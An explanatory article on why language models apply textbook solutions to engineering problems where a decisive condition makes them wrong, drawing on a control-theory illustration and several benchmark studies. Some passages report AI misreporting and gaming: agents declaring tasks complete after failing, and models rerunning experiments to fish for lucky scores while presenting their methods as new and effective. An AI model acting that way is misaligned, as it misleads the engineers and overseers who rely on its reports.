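# How language models misapply familiar knowledge to unfamiliar engineering problems

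## What it means to misapply a familiar pattern

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and engineers use them to tune controllers, size components and lay out circuits. The models can go wrong when a problem resembles one that textbooks have solved many times but differs in one important way. The model may give the textbook solution, correctly worked and clearly explained, and the design then fails for a reason the explanation doesn't mention.

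A **misapplied pattern** is a solution that is right for a familiar problem but is used on another problem where one of its assumptions fails. The **decisive condition** is the feature of the new problem that makes the familiar solution wrong. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong et al., 2026) gives an everyday example, in which someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which is good advice for almost any errand of 50 metres but wrong here because the car has to get there too.

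### Pretraining and learned defaults

Models acquire most of their general knowledge in **pretraining**, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) describes this as predicting next or missing words across billions or trillions of examples, most of them from the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The second stage, post-training, refines the model for particular uses. A model's ability to use Ohm's law comes largely from text in which people stated and used the law, since nobody enters it as a rule at either stage.

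*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining as teaching a model the distribution of language, or roughly which texts are likely. One consequence is the **learned default**, the answer, value or method a model tends to give, whatever the case, because it was common in training. Riddles show the effect. In a well-known one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday; the solution is that Friday is his horse. If the last word is changed to Monday, there is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, with extended reasoning switched off, on 30 riddles altered in this way. Their accuracy fell from 84.9% on the originals to 50.7% on the altered versions.

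Engineers rely on common methods every day, and these methods are common partly because they suit common cases. Using one by default does harm only when the problem has a decisive condition that the model's answer does not account for.

### Questions with an answer, and designs

Much of what people know about the abilities of language models comes from questions with one right answer, such as what current flows through a 100-ohm resistor at 5 volts (0.05 amperes). Anyone with an answer key can mark these questions, but a design task has no answer key because several different designs can meet the same need. Two competent engineers can design quite different brackets for the same shelf, and both may be fine. *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs, 2025*, from the American accreditor ABET, defines design as devising a system, component or process to meet needs and specifications within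 constraints, and lists generating several solutions as part of the work.

Some constraints matter more than others. A bracket that weighs 5% more than the client hoped is slightly worse, but one that snaps under the rated load is scrap, however light and cheap it is. Strength here is a **hard constraint**, a safety or feasibility requirement whose violation makes the whole design unusable. Exams usually give partial credit, but a design that meets nine requirements out of ten is worthless if the tenth is a hard constraint. Acceptable designs also vary so much that a faulty one does not stand out.

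For this reason, reading a design is a poor way to judge it. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) introduced a **benchmark** for engineering design (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models). It judges designs with **simulators**, software that computes how a proposed design would behave physically, and presents this as a move away from "textual plausibility" towards checking whether the design works. This is an improvement, but a simulator covers only the situations someone asks it to compute, and a **verifier**, a program that checks a finished design against its requirements, covers only the requirements someone wrote down.

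### Three other errors that look similar

An *invented fact* is false on its own. Kalai and colleagues asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. In engineering, an invented fact would be a part number that no manufacturer sells, or a melting point with no source. Looking up the item exposes the error, but looking up the parts of a misapplied pattern may not, because every formula and constant in it can be correct while the unstated claim that the formula covers this case is false.

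*Missing knowledge* is harder to tell apart from a misapplied pattern, since both can produce the same wrong design. Hu and colleagues separate the two with a second question. They write a biography that fits two similar scientists, add one fact that rules out one of them, and ask which scientist it describes. Then they ask about the deciding fact on its own. A model that answers the second question correctly but names the wrong scientist had access to the knowledge and failed to apply it. An engineer can easily run the same test on a design by asking the model, in a fresh conversation, whether the design's method is valid under the condition in doubt. If the model can't answer correctly, the natural remedy is **domain grounding**, which means supplying field-specific knowledge through documents, worked examples, expert guidance or further training. If the model correctly states the rule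 it broke in the design, it is less clear that supplying the rule again would help.

Published work often calls both errors "hallucination", but the word's scope varies. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods. Hu and colleagues also use it for answers that violate a constraint stated in the question, which includes the car wash example. A reported hallucination rate may therefore count either kind of error or both.

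An *arithmetic slip* produces a wrong number from a sound method. Safety regulators have long distinguished such slips from misapplied rules in human work. NOPSEMA's *Human factors*, guidance from Australia's offshore energy regulator, gives the example of writing 0.31 for 0.13, and classes it apart from the "incorrect application of a good rule", where a rule that worked before is applied to a similar situation and fails. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) observes that people in new and unexpected situations often fall back on rules they remember from similar ones. These errors closely resemble a language model's misapplied pattern in form, but the resemblance doesn't prove a common cause. Repeating a calculation catches an arithmetic slip, but when the pattern itself is misapplied, repetition gives the same result again and some unearned confidence in it.

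### An illustration: the runaway plant

The following case is an illustration, built to show the anatomy of the error. It does not record the behaviour of any model.

Control engineers call the thing they want to control, such as an oven, a motor or an aircraft, the *plant*. A *controller* drives the plant based on the gap between the target and the plant's measured output. Engineers describe both the plant and the controller with transfer functions, which are fractions in a variable s that encode how the output responds to the input. The values of s that make the denominator zero are the *poles*. A pole at the number p contributes a term e^(pt) to the behaviour over time t, which dies away if p is negative and grows without limit if p is positive.

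Take first the plant 1/(s+1). Its pole is at −1, so after a nudge it settles on its own, as a cup of tea cools to room temperature. Suppose the engineer wants the output to approach each new target smoothly, with an error that shrinks as e^(−2t) and falls below 2% in about 2 seconds. The transfer function for that response is 2/(s+2). A simple recipe delivers it, and Mirkin, in *Control Theory*, a lecture course at the Technion in Israel, sets it out under the heading of naive shaping. Call the plant P and the desired response T. The controller is then

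C = (1/P) × T/(1 − T).

The first factor cancels the plant's own dynamics, and the second replaces them with the desired dynamics. With T = 2/(s+2), the second factor is 2/s, so the controller is 2(s+1)/s. Multiplying the controller by the plant cancels the s+1 factors and leaves 2/s, an integrator that keeps adding correction as long as any error remains. Closing the feedback loop around it gives 2/(s+2), which is the desired T.

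The cancelled dynamics remain in the system. If a small constant disturbance of 0.01 acts on the plant's input, such as a draught on the oven or a slight offset in a motor's electronics, the output moves by 0.01(e^(−t) − e^(−2t)). It peaks at 0.0025 after about 0.7 seconds and returns to zero. The e^(−t) term is the plant's own settling, which is harmless because it decays.

Changing one sign gives the plant 1/(s−1), which has its pole at +1. Without control, any deviation grows by a factor of about 2.7 every second. The recipe gives the controller 2(s−1)/s. The s−1 factors cancel, leaving 2/s, and the response to a new target is again 2/(s+2). It settles in about 2 seconds with no overshoot, and its graph is identical to the one for the stable plant.

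Apply the same disturbance of 0.01. It enters between the controller and the plant, so its route to the output passes through the plant alone, and the factor s−1 in the denominator finds no partner to cancel it. The output is

y(t) = 0.01(e^t − e^(−2t))/3.

After 2 seconds the deviation is 0.025, which is easy to overlook. By 5.7 seconds it is as large as a target step of 1, and after 10 seconds it is about 73. A real machine would have hit its stops or broken well before then.

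The controller measures this error, but its correction does not grow with the error, because the factor s−1 in its numerator blocks signals of the form e^t. An engineer watching the controller's output would see it settle at −0.01, which exactly balances the disturbance. By then the plant has already drifted a little, and a plant of this kind keeps drifting without further input.

The failure can also occur without a disturbance. If the true plant is 1/(s−1.01) and the controller is unchanged, the cancellation is slightly off and the response to a new target grows without bound. After 5 seconds the error is about a third of the step, but a plot that stops at 2 seconds looks normal.

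The recipe assumes that whatever it cancels would have died out anyway, and the runaway plant breaks that assumption because of a minus sign. In Mirkin's words, "only stable pole-zero cancellations are legal". (A *zero* is a value of s that makes a numerator vanish.) *On the Internal Stability of Diffusively Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) calls breaking this rule a "consensual taboo" in feedback control, yet finds forbidden cancellations built into a whole class of control laws for networked machines, so specialists can miss the fault too. Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, teaches nearly the same example as the one above. He gives students the response to a new target, remarks that it looks fine, and then shows that the system is unstable. Four transfer functions describe a loop of this type, and three of them are stable here. He calls showing only the response to the target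 "a common omission in many papers and books".

A sound controller for the runaway plant is 5 + 4/s. It applies five times the present error plus four times the accumulated error, without cancelling any of the plant's poles. The closed-loop denominator is s(s−1) + 5s + 4 = (s+2)², so both poles are at −2 and every term decays. The disturbance of 0.01 now moves the output by 0.01·t·e^(−2t), which peaks at about 0.0018 after half a second.

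On the usual check, this controller looks worse than the broken one, because its response to a new target overshoots by 28% and takes about 3 seconds to settle. A controller that acts on the error alone cannot avoid overshoot with this plant, though smoothing the target before it enters the loop removes it. According to Mirkin, the target response T of any stable loop must equal 1 at the plant's unstable pole, which here is s = 1. At that point, T is 9/9 with the sound controller and 2/3 with the cancelling one. The condition forces the error to change sign, so the output has to pass the target before it comes back, and no stable loop of this kind could have produced the smooth curve that looked ideal.

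Suppose a model proposes both controllers and receives **intermediate feedback**, meaning measured results returned while it is still designing. If those results cover only the response to a new target, the controller that fails will look better, and a verifier that checks only that response will pass it. Testing the recipe's assumption by finding the pole that the controller cancels and checking its sign takes less work than using either the feedback or the verifier.

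## Which technical problems invite the error

Control textbooks cover the runaway plant at length, so an engineer who suspects the bad controller can look up the rule it breaks. For many other problems, there is less to look up. An engineer can still roughly judge beforehand how prone a problem is to the error by asking how much public text covers that kind of problem, how new or private the software is, whether its settings mean what they mean elsewhere, whether several physical effects interact, and whether a standard solution exists. The problem's difficulty for a person is a much weaker guide.

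### Hard questions that models now answer well

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Published scores in physics looked far worse until September 2026, when *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) re-examined six benchmarks. Physicists, most of them at Yale, reviewed the questions in their own subfields to determine whether the model, the grading program or the question was at fault.

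When an answer was marked wrong, the question or the grader was usually at fault. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is the same number. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after auditors removed the flawed questions and corrected the grading. On CritPt, a set of research-style physics problems, the auditors fixed the questions where they could and kept 54. The model averaged 87.5% on these and solved 94.4% of them at least once in four attempts. The average is the more relevant figure for an engineer who asks once and has no answer key.

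Models misapply familiar patterns even here. Ansari and colleagues examined 45 questions, out of 462 in the corrected sets, on which GPT-5.6 Sol gave fewer than two acceptable answers in four attempts. In one, a projectile explodes in flight. Textbooks teach that the centre of mass of the fragments continues along the original path, and in all four attempts the model applied this to the places where the fragments land. That requires a further assumption, because fragments can land at different times, so their landing places do not describe the system at any single instant. In another question, the model made three attempts using a minus sign from a published paper that computes a related quantity. The paper is correct, but its sign does not belong in the new calculation.

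Few such errors remain on questions of this type. The questions became manageable because a good examination question includes everything needed to determine a single answer, and the auditors removed or repaired those that did not. Few engineering problems come with all the information needed to do this.

### Little public data, and tools that are new or private

AI companies seldom disclose their training data, so outsiders can't count how often a subject occurs in it. For programming languages, they can make a rough estimate by counting the projects (*repositories*) in each language on GitHub, a website that hosts a great deal of public code. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) gave four models the same 227 hard programming tasks in each of nine languages.

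| Languages | GitHub repositories in each (July 2025) | Tasks solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Python, Java | 18.7 to 21.5 million | 59–89% |
| R, Lua, Haskell, Julia, Racket | 22,200 to 981,000 | 27–84% |
| Gleam, MoonBit | 400 to 2,900 | 0–1% |

The middle group has about 20 to 1,000 times fewer repositories than Python, yet its scores overlap with those of the top group. Languages with fewer repositories than that score far lower. Gleam and MoonBit are ordinary general-purpose languages, so their design is unlikely to be the cause, but both are new. When Gleam reached its first stable version in March 2024, the models' known training cutoffs had passed or were about to, and only 7 MoonBit repositories existed.

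Adding some of the missing data helped, which is a stronger reason to blame its absence. Giagnorio and colleagues continued pretraining two open models on the code they could collect in the two languages. The success rate on the hard tasks rose to about 15%, and to more than 25% when they also transferred the ability to follow instructions from a sister model. The four models in the table, which include GPT-4o and o3-mini, are old by now, and a current model may write Gleam well. The gap will now affect whatever appeared after that model's training data ended.

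New tools also reuse old words with different meanings. MoonBit uses *Array* for what Python programmers call a list and *FixedArray* for what they call an array. A person or model that assumes the Python meaning of "array" picks the wrong structure.

Newer models did no better on stranger languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) set 80 problems in five deliberately awkward programming languages and included full documentation in the prompt. The best models solved all 80 in Python or JavaScript, but their best result in any of the five languages was 11.2%. That was in Befunge-98, where the program is a two-dimensional grid and execution can move in any direction. No model solved anything in Whitespace, whose programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The models solved only problems from the easiest of four tiers, which includes tasks such as adding two integers, when given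 the documentation alone or with three worked examples.

The amount of available data does not by itself explain these figures. Brainfuck had 2,028 tagged projects on GitHub, compared with 125 for Whitespace and 86 for Befunge-98, but the best score in it was 6.2%. How far a language departs from familiar ones evidently matters too, and an engineer's in-house scripting language will usually depart less than Whitespace does. Gleam and MoonBit are the better comparison for a company's private tools, which is why Giagnorio and colleagues chose them.

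Exposure can also vary within a single tool. Computer-aided design (CAD) programs build solid parts from operations. The most common is extrusion, which pulls a flat sketched outline straight into a block. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 17,900 parts from 106 industrial families, such as springs, gears and drills, for *BenchCAD*, and asked models to write a program for a part from four views of it. The models often got the outer shape roughly right, but they tended to use a sketch and an extrusion in place of a sweep, which drags an outline along a curve to make something like a coil spring.

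Sketch-and-extrude also dominates the public collections that developers use to train specialised CAD models, and according to Zhang and colleagues none of the released collections contains a helical sweep. The models' reliance on sketch-and-extrude looks very much like a learned default, though Zhang and colleagues did not trace the general-purpose models' choices to their training data. When they trained a small model on their own parts, it improved much more on the families it had seen than on those they had held back. Simple edits to an existing program were nearly solved by May 2026, but edits that combine several steps remained hard. In August, *CADEngBench* (2026) found that models still struggled with functional edits and with fitting parts together precisely.

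An engineer can check for this sign with little effort by giving the model a small job with a known result that uses the same operation in the tool as the design. A good answer to a different job in the same tool is weak evidence that the model can handle that operation, as the springs example shows.

### Settings whose meaning changes between solvers

When a model misuses a setting that has a familiar name but an unfamiliar meaning, the program still produces a result, so the mistake is harder to notice than one in an unfamiliar programming language, where the code often fails to run.

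A *solver* is a program that approximates an answer step by step and stops when it meets a set tolerance. The same tolerance setting can mean different things in different solvers. In one, it may limit the estimated error, while in another it may limit the change from one step to the next. Suppose each step removes 1% of the remaining error, and someone sets the tolerance to 0.000001, a common value in examples. The first solver stops when the error is about 0.000001. The second stops when a step changes the answer by 0.000001. That change is only 1% of the error, so the error is still about 0.0001, a hundred times larger than intended. If the design depends on differences of 0.00005, the second result is useless.

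Physicists have similar trouble with conventions. One CritPt problem gave the strength of a magnetic interaction as 1 without stating which of two common definitions of the spin operators it multiplied. The two definitions give energies that differ by a factor of four. Ansari and colleagues counted this as a fault in the question and added the missing formula. An engineer using a simulator likewise has to find the definition of each important setting in the manual and put it in the prompt. Asking the model to define the setting first, and comparing its answer with the manual, shows whether the prompt needs the definition.

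### Coupled physics and chains of programs

Two standard calculations can each be right and still give a wrong answer when the effects they describe act on each other. Suppose a power component gives off 5 watts when cold, and its mounting warms by 10 degrees for every watt. Doing the electrical calculation first and the thermal one second gives a rise of 50 degrees. Now let the component's heat output increase by 1% of its cold value for each degree of warming. The rise T must then satisfy

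T = 10 × 5 × (1 + 0.01T) = 50 + 0.5T,

so T is 100 degrees, twice the first answer. At 2% per degree the equation becomes T = 50 + T, which has no solution, and the temperature climbs until something breaks or the assumptions change. The textbook order of work, one effect after the other, assumes that the later effect does not feed back into the earlier one. A useful question before starting is whether any result of the second calculation is also an input to the first.

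Software can be coupled more loosely, when one program's output becomes the next program's input. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) built 1,301 tasks around 26 professional programs for work such as mechanical design, simulation, circuit layout and machining. It tested seven models as **agents**, meaning that each model ran the software itself over many steps towards a goal. Programs then measured the finished files. Most tasks treated each requirement as a hard constraint, so missing one meant a score of zero.

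On the 306 tasks that all seven models attempted, Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 44.7 points out of 100. It scored 50.3 on tasks confined to one designated program and 8.3 on tasks that required several. Across all seven models, 6 of 168 runs (3.6%) on the multi-program tasks succeeded. Gao and colleagues examined four of the failures in detail. In one, an imported drawing had lost its scale. In another, later steps could not read a table because a column had the wrong name. In a third, the agent had entered a load as a pressure when the task called for a force.

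A further comparison suggests that prescribing the chain of programs caused much of the difficulty. Four of the multi-program tasks also had a free version, in which the agent could choose its own software and route and was judged only on the final design. All 28 runs with the prescribed chain failed, while 13 of the 28 free runs succeeded. Engineers should therefore be wary of prescribing a chain they don't need, and should inspect the files at every handover if they do need one.

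*EngiWorld* counts failures of every kind, and misapplied patterns can explain only some of them. Agents that worked by mouse and screenshot failed mostly because they ran out of permitted steps, which is little evidence about their engineering. The stronger models failed differently. GPT-5.6 Sol declared the job done in 87% of its failures. One model, which *EngiWorld* does not name in its summary of failures, cut a microfluidic channel from the wrong face of the part. After an error like this, the agent's final report may still state that the design meets every requirement.

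### Problems without a standard solution

To test a model on a problem that has no standard solution, researchers need a good solution that the model cannot have seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's unseen solution was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent training technique in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Two models whose training data did not include the SDPO paper each received 3,000 hours on AI processors, with no internet access. They had to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one, run the experiments and write up the result.

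GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training considerably. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains that did not come from the method, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods the model had access to. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a higher best score by chance, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups presented the methods as new and effective, so, as with the controller that cancels an unstable pole, a persuasive explanation accompanied a design that did little of what it was meant to do.

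While Epoch was finishing the study, newer models came out that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper and showed signs of having memorised it. GPT-6 Astra reached the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without naming it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried SDPO, got several poor results and gave it up. Neither matched the original paper, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text. Knowing the method helped, but implementing it was a separate difficulty. A published solution to a design problem therefore makes the error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

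Models have solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, but when Ansari and colleagues applied the same kind of agents to several open problems in theoretical physics, the agents fully solved none of them. A plausible reason is that mathematical results are easier to check. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify. A program can check every line of a formal proof, but an engineer with a novel design often has to decide what to measure before anyone can check it. If nobody on the project knows what test would expose a bad design, that is probably a worse sign than a shortage of examples.

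### How far faulty benchmarks explain the low scores

The physics audit gives reason to ask whether models fail at the harder work or the tests are broken. The auditors classified 308 apparent errors across the six benchmarks and attributed only 19 to the model. Low scores from the old tests still circulate. Artificial Analysis' *CritPt* page, which keeps results on the original problems, lists a top score of 35.7%, from Claude Fable 5.2, although a revised set has since been released.

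Faulty questions only partly explain the CritPt results. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 audited problems before their wording was repaired, compared with a published 32.3% on all 70. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of that gap to differences in evaluation. They worked out their own reference answers and let the model use tools, whereas Artificial Analysis runs the problems without an agent's tools. Some of the improvement may therefore come from access to tools.

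The objection applies in part to *EngiWorld*. All seven models scored zero on 129 of the 306 tasks, and in four of the physics benchmarks the auditors found most of the faults by looking at questions a model had missed at every attempt. Gao and colleagues tested their checking programs on reference solutions, other valid solutions and deliberately flawed ones, and experts reviewed each task, but an outside audit might still raise the score of 44.7. The 3.6% needs more caution because the multi-program tasks also check intermediate files, so a usable final design can fail because of an earlier step. That is a real failure for an engineer whose colleagues need those files, but the free version of the tasks is a fairer measure for one who wants only the finished part.

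*BenchCAD* is more likely to score models too high than too low. Its main score for generated parts measures how much the model's shape overlaps the correct one, and a part can overlap well but lack the detail that makes it work. Zhang and colleagues therefore added separate scores for fine features and for the use of essential operations.

The rare-language results are much harder to explain away. Sharma and Chopra used the same problems and test procedure for every language, and the best models scored 100% in Python, so bad questions cannot account for the lower scores in rare languages. The awkwardness of those languages can explain some of the drop, but this explanation is weaker for Gleam, whose creator looked over 50 of the translated tasks and found no major fault.

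Epoch's test had no answer key that could be wrong, but it rests on one technique. SDPO was already known to work when Epoch chose it, and most ideas that human researchers try don't work. A human team given the same processors and a single attempt might also have fallen short of SDPO, so the 15% is a comparison with a human success rather than a typical effort.

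## Why training leads models to reuse familiar solutions

In pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, and the training software then adjusts the model to make the piece that actually came next more probable. This procedure does not check whether a solution suits a problem. The model improves by matching what people wrote, and people wrote mostly about common problems.

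### From frequent text to a learned default

A training set might contain 1,001 documents that each describe a plant and then give a controller for it. In 1,000 of them, the plant is stable and the controller follows the cancelling recipe. In the other, the plant is unstable and the controller is different. A model that ignores this difference and always gives the recipe a probability of 99.9% predicts the controller almost perfectly in 1,000 documents and badly in one.

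Learning to use the sign of the pole would improve the model's predictions by only about 0.011 bits per document, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If the two kinds of plant were equally common, the improvement would be one bit, nearly 90 times as large. Training therefore rewards a model less for learning what distinguishes an exception when that exception is rarer.

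Surface cues also lead models to reuse familiar solutions. A transfer function, a settling time and a request for a controller usually precede the familiar recipe in training documents. The same cues appear in problems where the recipe doesn't apply, and a single minus sign may be the only difference.

Kalai and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which the decisive condition has no effect on the answer. A trigram model, common in the 1980s, predicts each word from the two words before it. Suppose it has to finish the sentence "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but the word that decides between them is too far back for the model to use, so it must be wrong at least half the time. Today's models can use the whole prompt, but it is unclear how much the deciding word influences their answers.

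### The odds in favour of the familiar problem

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives an idealised answer. The odds between two possibilities after seeing a cue equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by how many times more likely the cue is under the first possibility than under the second.

Suppose the familiar problem is 1,000 times as common in the training text as the unfamiliar one, and the prompt contains the decisive condition, which is 50 times as likely to appear with the unfamiliar problem. Despite this strong evidence for the unfamiliar problem, the model would still favour the familiar solution, because the odds that the problem is the familiar one are 1,000/50, or 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

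A second, independent cue of the same strength lowers the odds of the familiar problem to 20/50, or 0.4 to 1, which is a probability of 29%. Repeating the first cue in other words adds little because it isn't independent evidence. A separate observation, such as that the machine drifts away when the controller is off, should add more.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model is unlikely to have learned perfectly which inputs go with which outputs. Where the model's estimate leaves room for more than one answer, the more common answer has the advantage, even in tasks with no element of chance. The 50-to-1 figure for the minus sign reflects this imperfect learning. In an exact calculation, the minus sign would settle the matter, however common each problem is.

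These calculations describe the incentive that pretraining creates, not the network's computation. McCoy and colleagues say the same about their own use of Bayes' rule. The calculations predict the direction of errors but not their number, and later training that rewards correct answers can change that incentive.

Giving the familiar solution a 95% probability would be reasonable if prompts resembled the training text, because 20 out of every 21 prompts with that cue would call for it. But an engineer working on a new kind of device sends only prompts that call for a different solution.

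### The same task under a rarer rule

If frequency in training matters, a model should do worse on a rarer version of an equally hard task. McCoy and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Anyone who can decode a shift of 13 can decode a shift of 12, but 13 is popular on internet forums for hiding spoilers, and 12 is more than 100 times rarer. GPT-4 correctly decoded a message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". When the same message had a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent but almost entirely wrong.

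GPT-4 also did better when the correct answer was a likely sequence of words. With the common cipher, it decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were ordinary sentences and 13% when they were improbable strings of words.

Models sometimes get unfamiliar problems wrong without misapplying a familiar pattern. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. When told to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of the correct 490.2. The Fahrenheit formula would have given 622.4, so the model had not simply substituted it, but had become less accurate on a less common calculation.

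Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed one default rule in each of 11 tasks. They also tested comprehension of the new rule with a simpler question. For base 9, for example, they asked which number follows a given one, because base 9 has no digit 9 and 8 is followed by 10. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on three of the tasks when prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Simpler question |
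|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 in place of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Work out what a program returns | Lists count from 1 in place of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |

Random guessing would score 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 had almost no skill left there, although it could state where the pieces stood.

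GPT-4 added more accurately in the number bases that programmers use, scoring 74.0% in base 16 and 60.2% in base 8, than in base 11 (56.5%) or base 9 (38.6%). Base 9 is closer to base 10 than base 16 is, but people write in it far less. These results make it less likely that GPT-4 struggled with the changed addition tasks simply because they were harder, though Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out this explanation for every task.

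GPT-4 is several generations old, and the size of these gaps is now only of historical interest. The studies still matter because they varied how familiar the task was while keeping the task itself nearly the same, which is seldom possible with a benchmark of real designs.

### Surface cues and the nearest known method

The calculation above also assumed that irrelevant features can lead a model to retrieve a solution. To test that directly, researchers have to control the model's training data. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) from MIT, Northeastern University and Meta further trained three open models on 21,606 short statements linking pairs of names, such as a city and its country. Each type of link had its own sentence pattern, a fixed order of nouns, verbs, adverbs and other parts of speech. The researchers then varied the words and the pattern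 separately.

In the largest of the three models, the order of the parts of speech affected the answer more than the meaning did. The model completed 94% of statements correctly when they followed the pattern it had learned for that type of relationship. When a key word was replaced with its opposite, which changed the meaning, it still gave the original answer 93% of the time. When the meaning stayed the same but the pattern came from another subject, accuracy fell to 40%.

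In the study's best-known example, a model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern as "Where is Paris located?". But the three specially trained models gave the linked answer to nonsense sentences of this kind only 13% to 24% of the time, so a familiar pattern alone was usually not enough to produce it.

The evidence on commercial models is weaker. GPT-4o's accuracy at labelling short texts as positive or negative was 69% with patterns classed as familiar and 36% with patterns classed as unfamiliar. Shaib and colleagues could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on the texts. They also classed a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it, so part of the drop results from their method. They did not test any reasoning models.

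If the effect carries over to engineering, a problem phrased like a textbook exercise is more likely to get the textbook solution. An engineer can easily check this by describing the same case without the stock phrases and seeing whether the model still chooses that method.

A model can reuse a whole method because a new task resembles a familiar one, just as it can repeat an answer because it recognizes a sentence pattern. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small models from scratch on letter puzzles, so the researchers knew everything the models had seen. The puzzles combined two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. The models wrote down the intermediate result and then the final answer.

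The models had to apply two operations in a row to a string of letters. Each operation either shifted every letter 13 places through the alphabet or moved the first letter to the end, so there were four possible combinations. The models got 100% of the solutions right on combinations they had seen in training, but only 0.01% when they were trained on three combinations and tested on the fourth. In that test, they always got the intermediate result right but almost always got the final answer wrong, because they fell back on the most similar combination they had learned. For example, a model of this kind asked to shift APPLE twice would correctly write NCCYR, but then move the first letter to the end and give CCYRN. The right answer is APPLE, because two shifts of 13 bring each letter back to where it started.

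Length had a similar effect. Models trained only on four-letter strings added letters to shorter strings and dropped letters from longer ones, bringing both to four letters.

This is a very pure example of a misapplied pattern, but the models were unusually limited. They had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and had been trained only on letter puzzles. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends in two ordinary pretrained models after further training on the puzzles, though these models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, were also small by current standards.

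They also prove an upper limit on how far a model's expected error on new problems can exceed its error in training. The limit rises as the new problems differ more from the old ones. Because it is only an upper limit, it does not rule out failure on unfamiliar problems, but it does not predict failure either.

### Why the answer comes without a warning

Models often present a familiar solution without warning that it may not apply, partly because of how people score them. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the chance of being right is p, an answer earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing therefore earns a higher average score whenever p is above zero.

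In 2025, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting doubt. The exception, WildBench, grades on a scale and can give partial credit for it.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100. The first answers "I don't know" to the remaining 30, while the second guesses and gets 6 right. The cautious model scores 70 and the guesser 76, so the model that gave 24 wrong answers ranks higher. A company that keeps whichever version of a model scores best will tend to keep the guesser. A design test also rewards guessing if a failed design and a refusal both score zero.

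Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. For a threshold of 90% the penalty is 9 points. For 75% it is 3 points, although the paper misprints it as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds. With a penalty of 3, the guesser's score falls from 76 to 4 and the cautious model still has 70.

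The scoring explains why a model might not express doubts that its probabilities already reflect, and better scoring would help with those. It would do less for a misapplied pattern, because the frequencies may leave the model with little doubt to express. In the idealised calculation, a single strong cue left the familiar problem with a probability of 95%, so a model acting on those odds would answer even with the 90% threshold in force.

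Further training can also make a model's stated probabilities less reliable. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities matched its success rate well after pretraining, but less well after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers. An engineer who asks a model how sure it is should therefore not treat a high percentage as evidence that the method fits the case.

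### Whether the knowledge is missing or goes unused

The simplest alternative explanation is that the model never learned what it needed. This seems largely right for the new programming languages Gleam and MoonBit, since further training on them raised the scores. It also fits the letter puzzles, where Zhao and colleagues quickly fixed the failure by adding a tiny share of the missing examples, about 0.015%.

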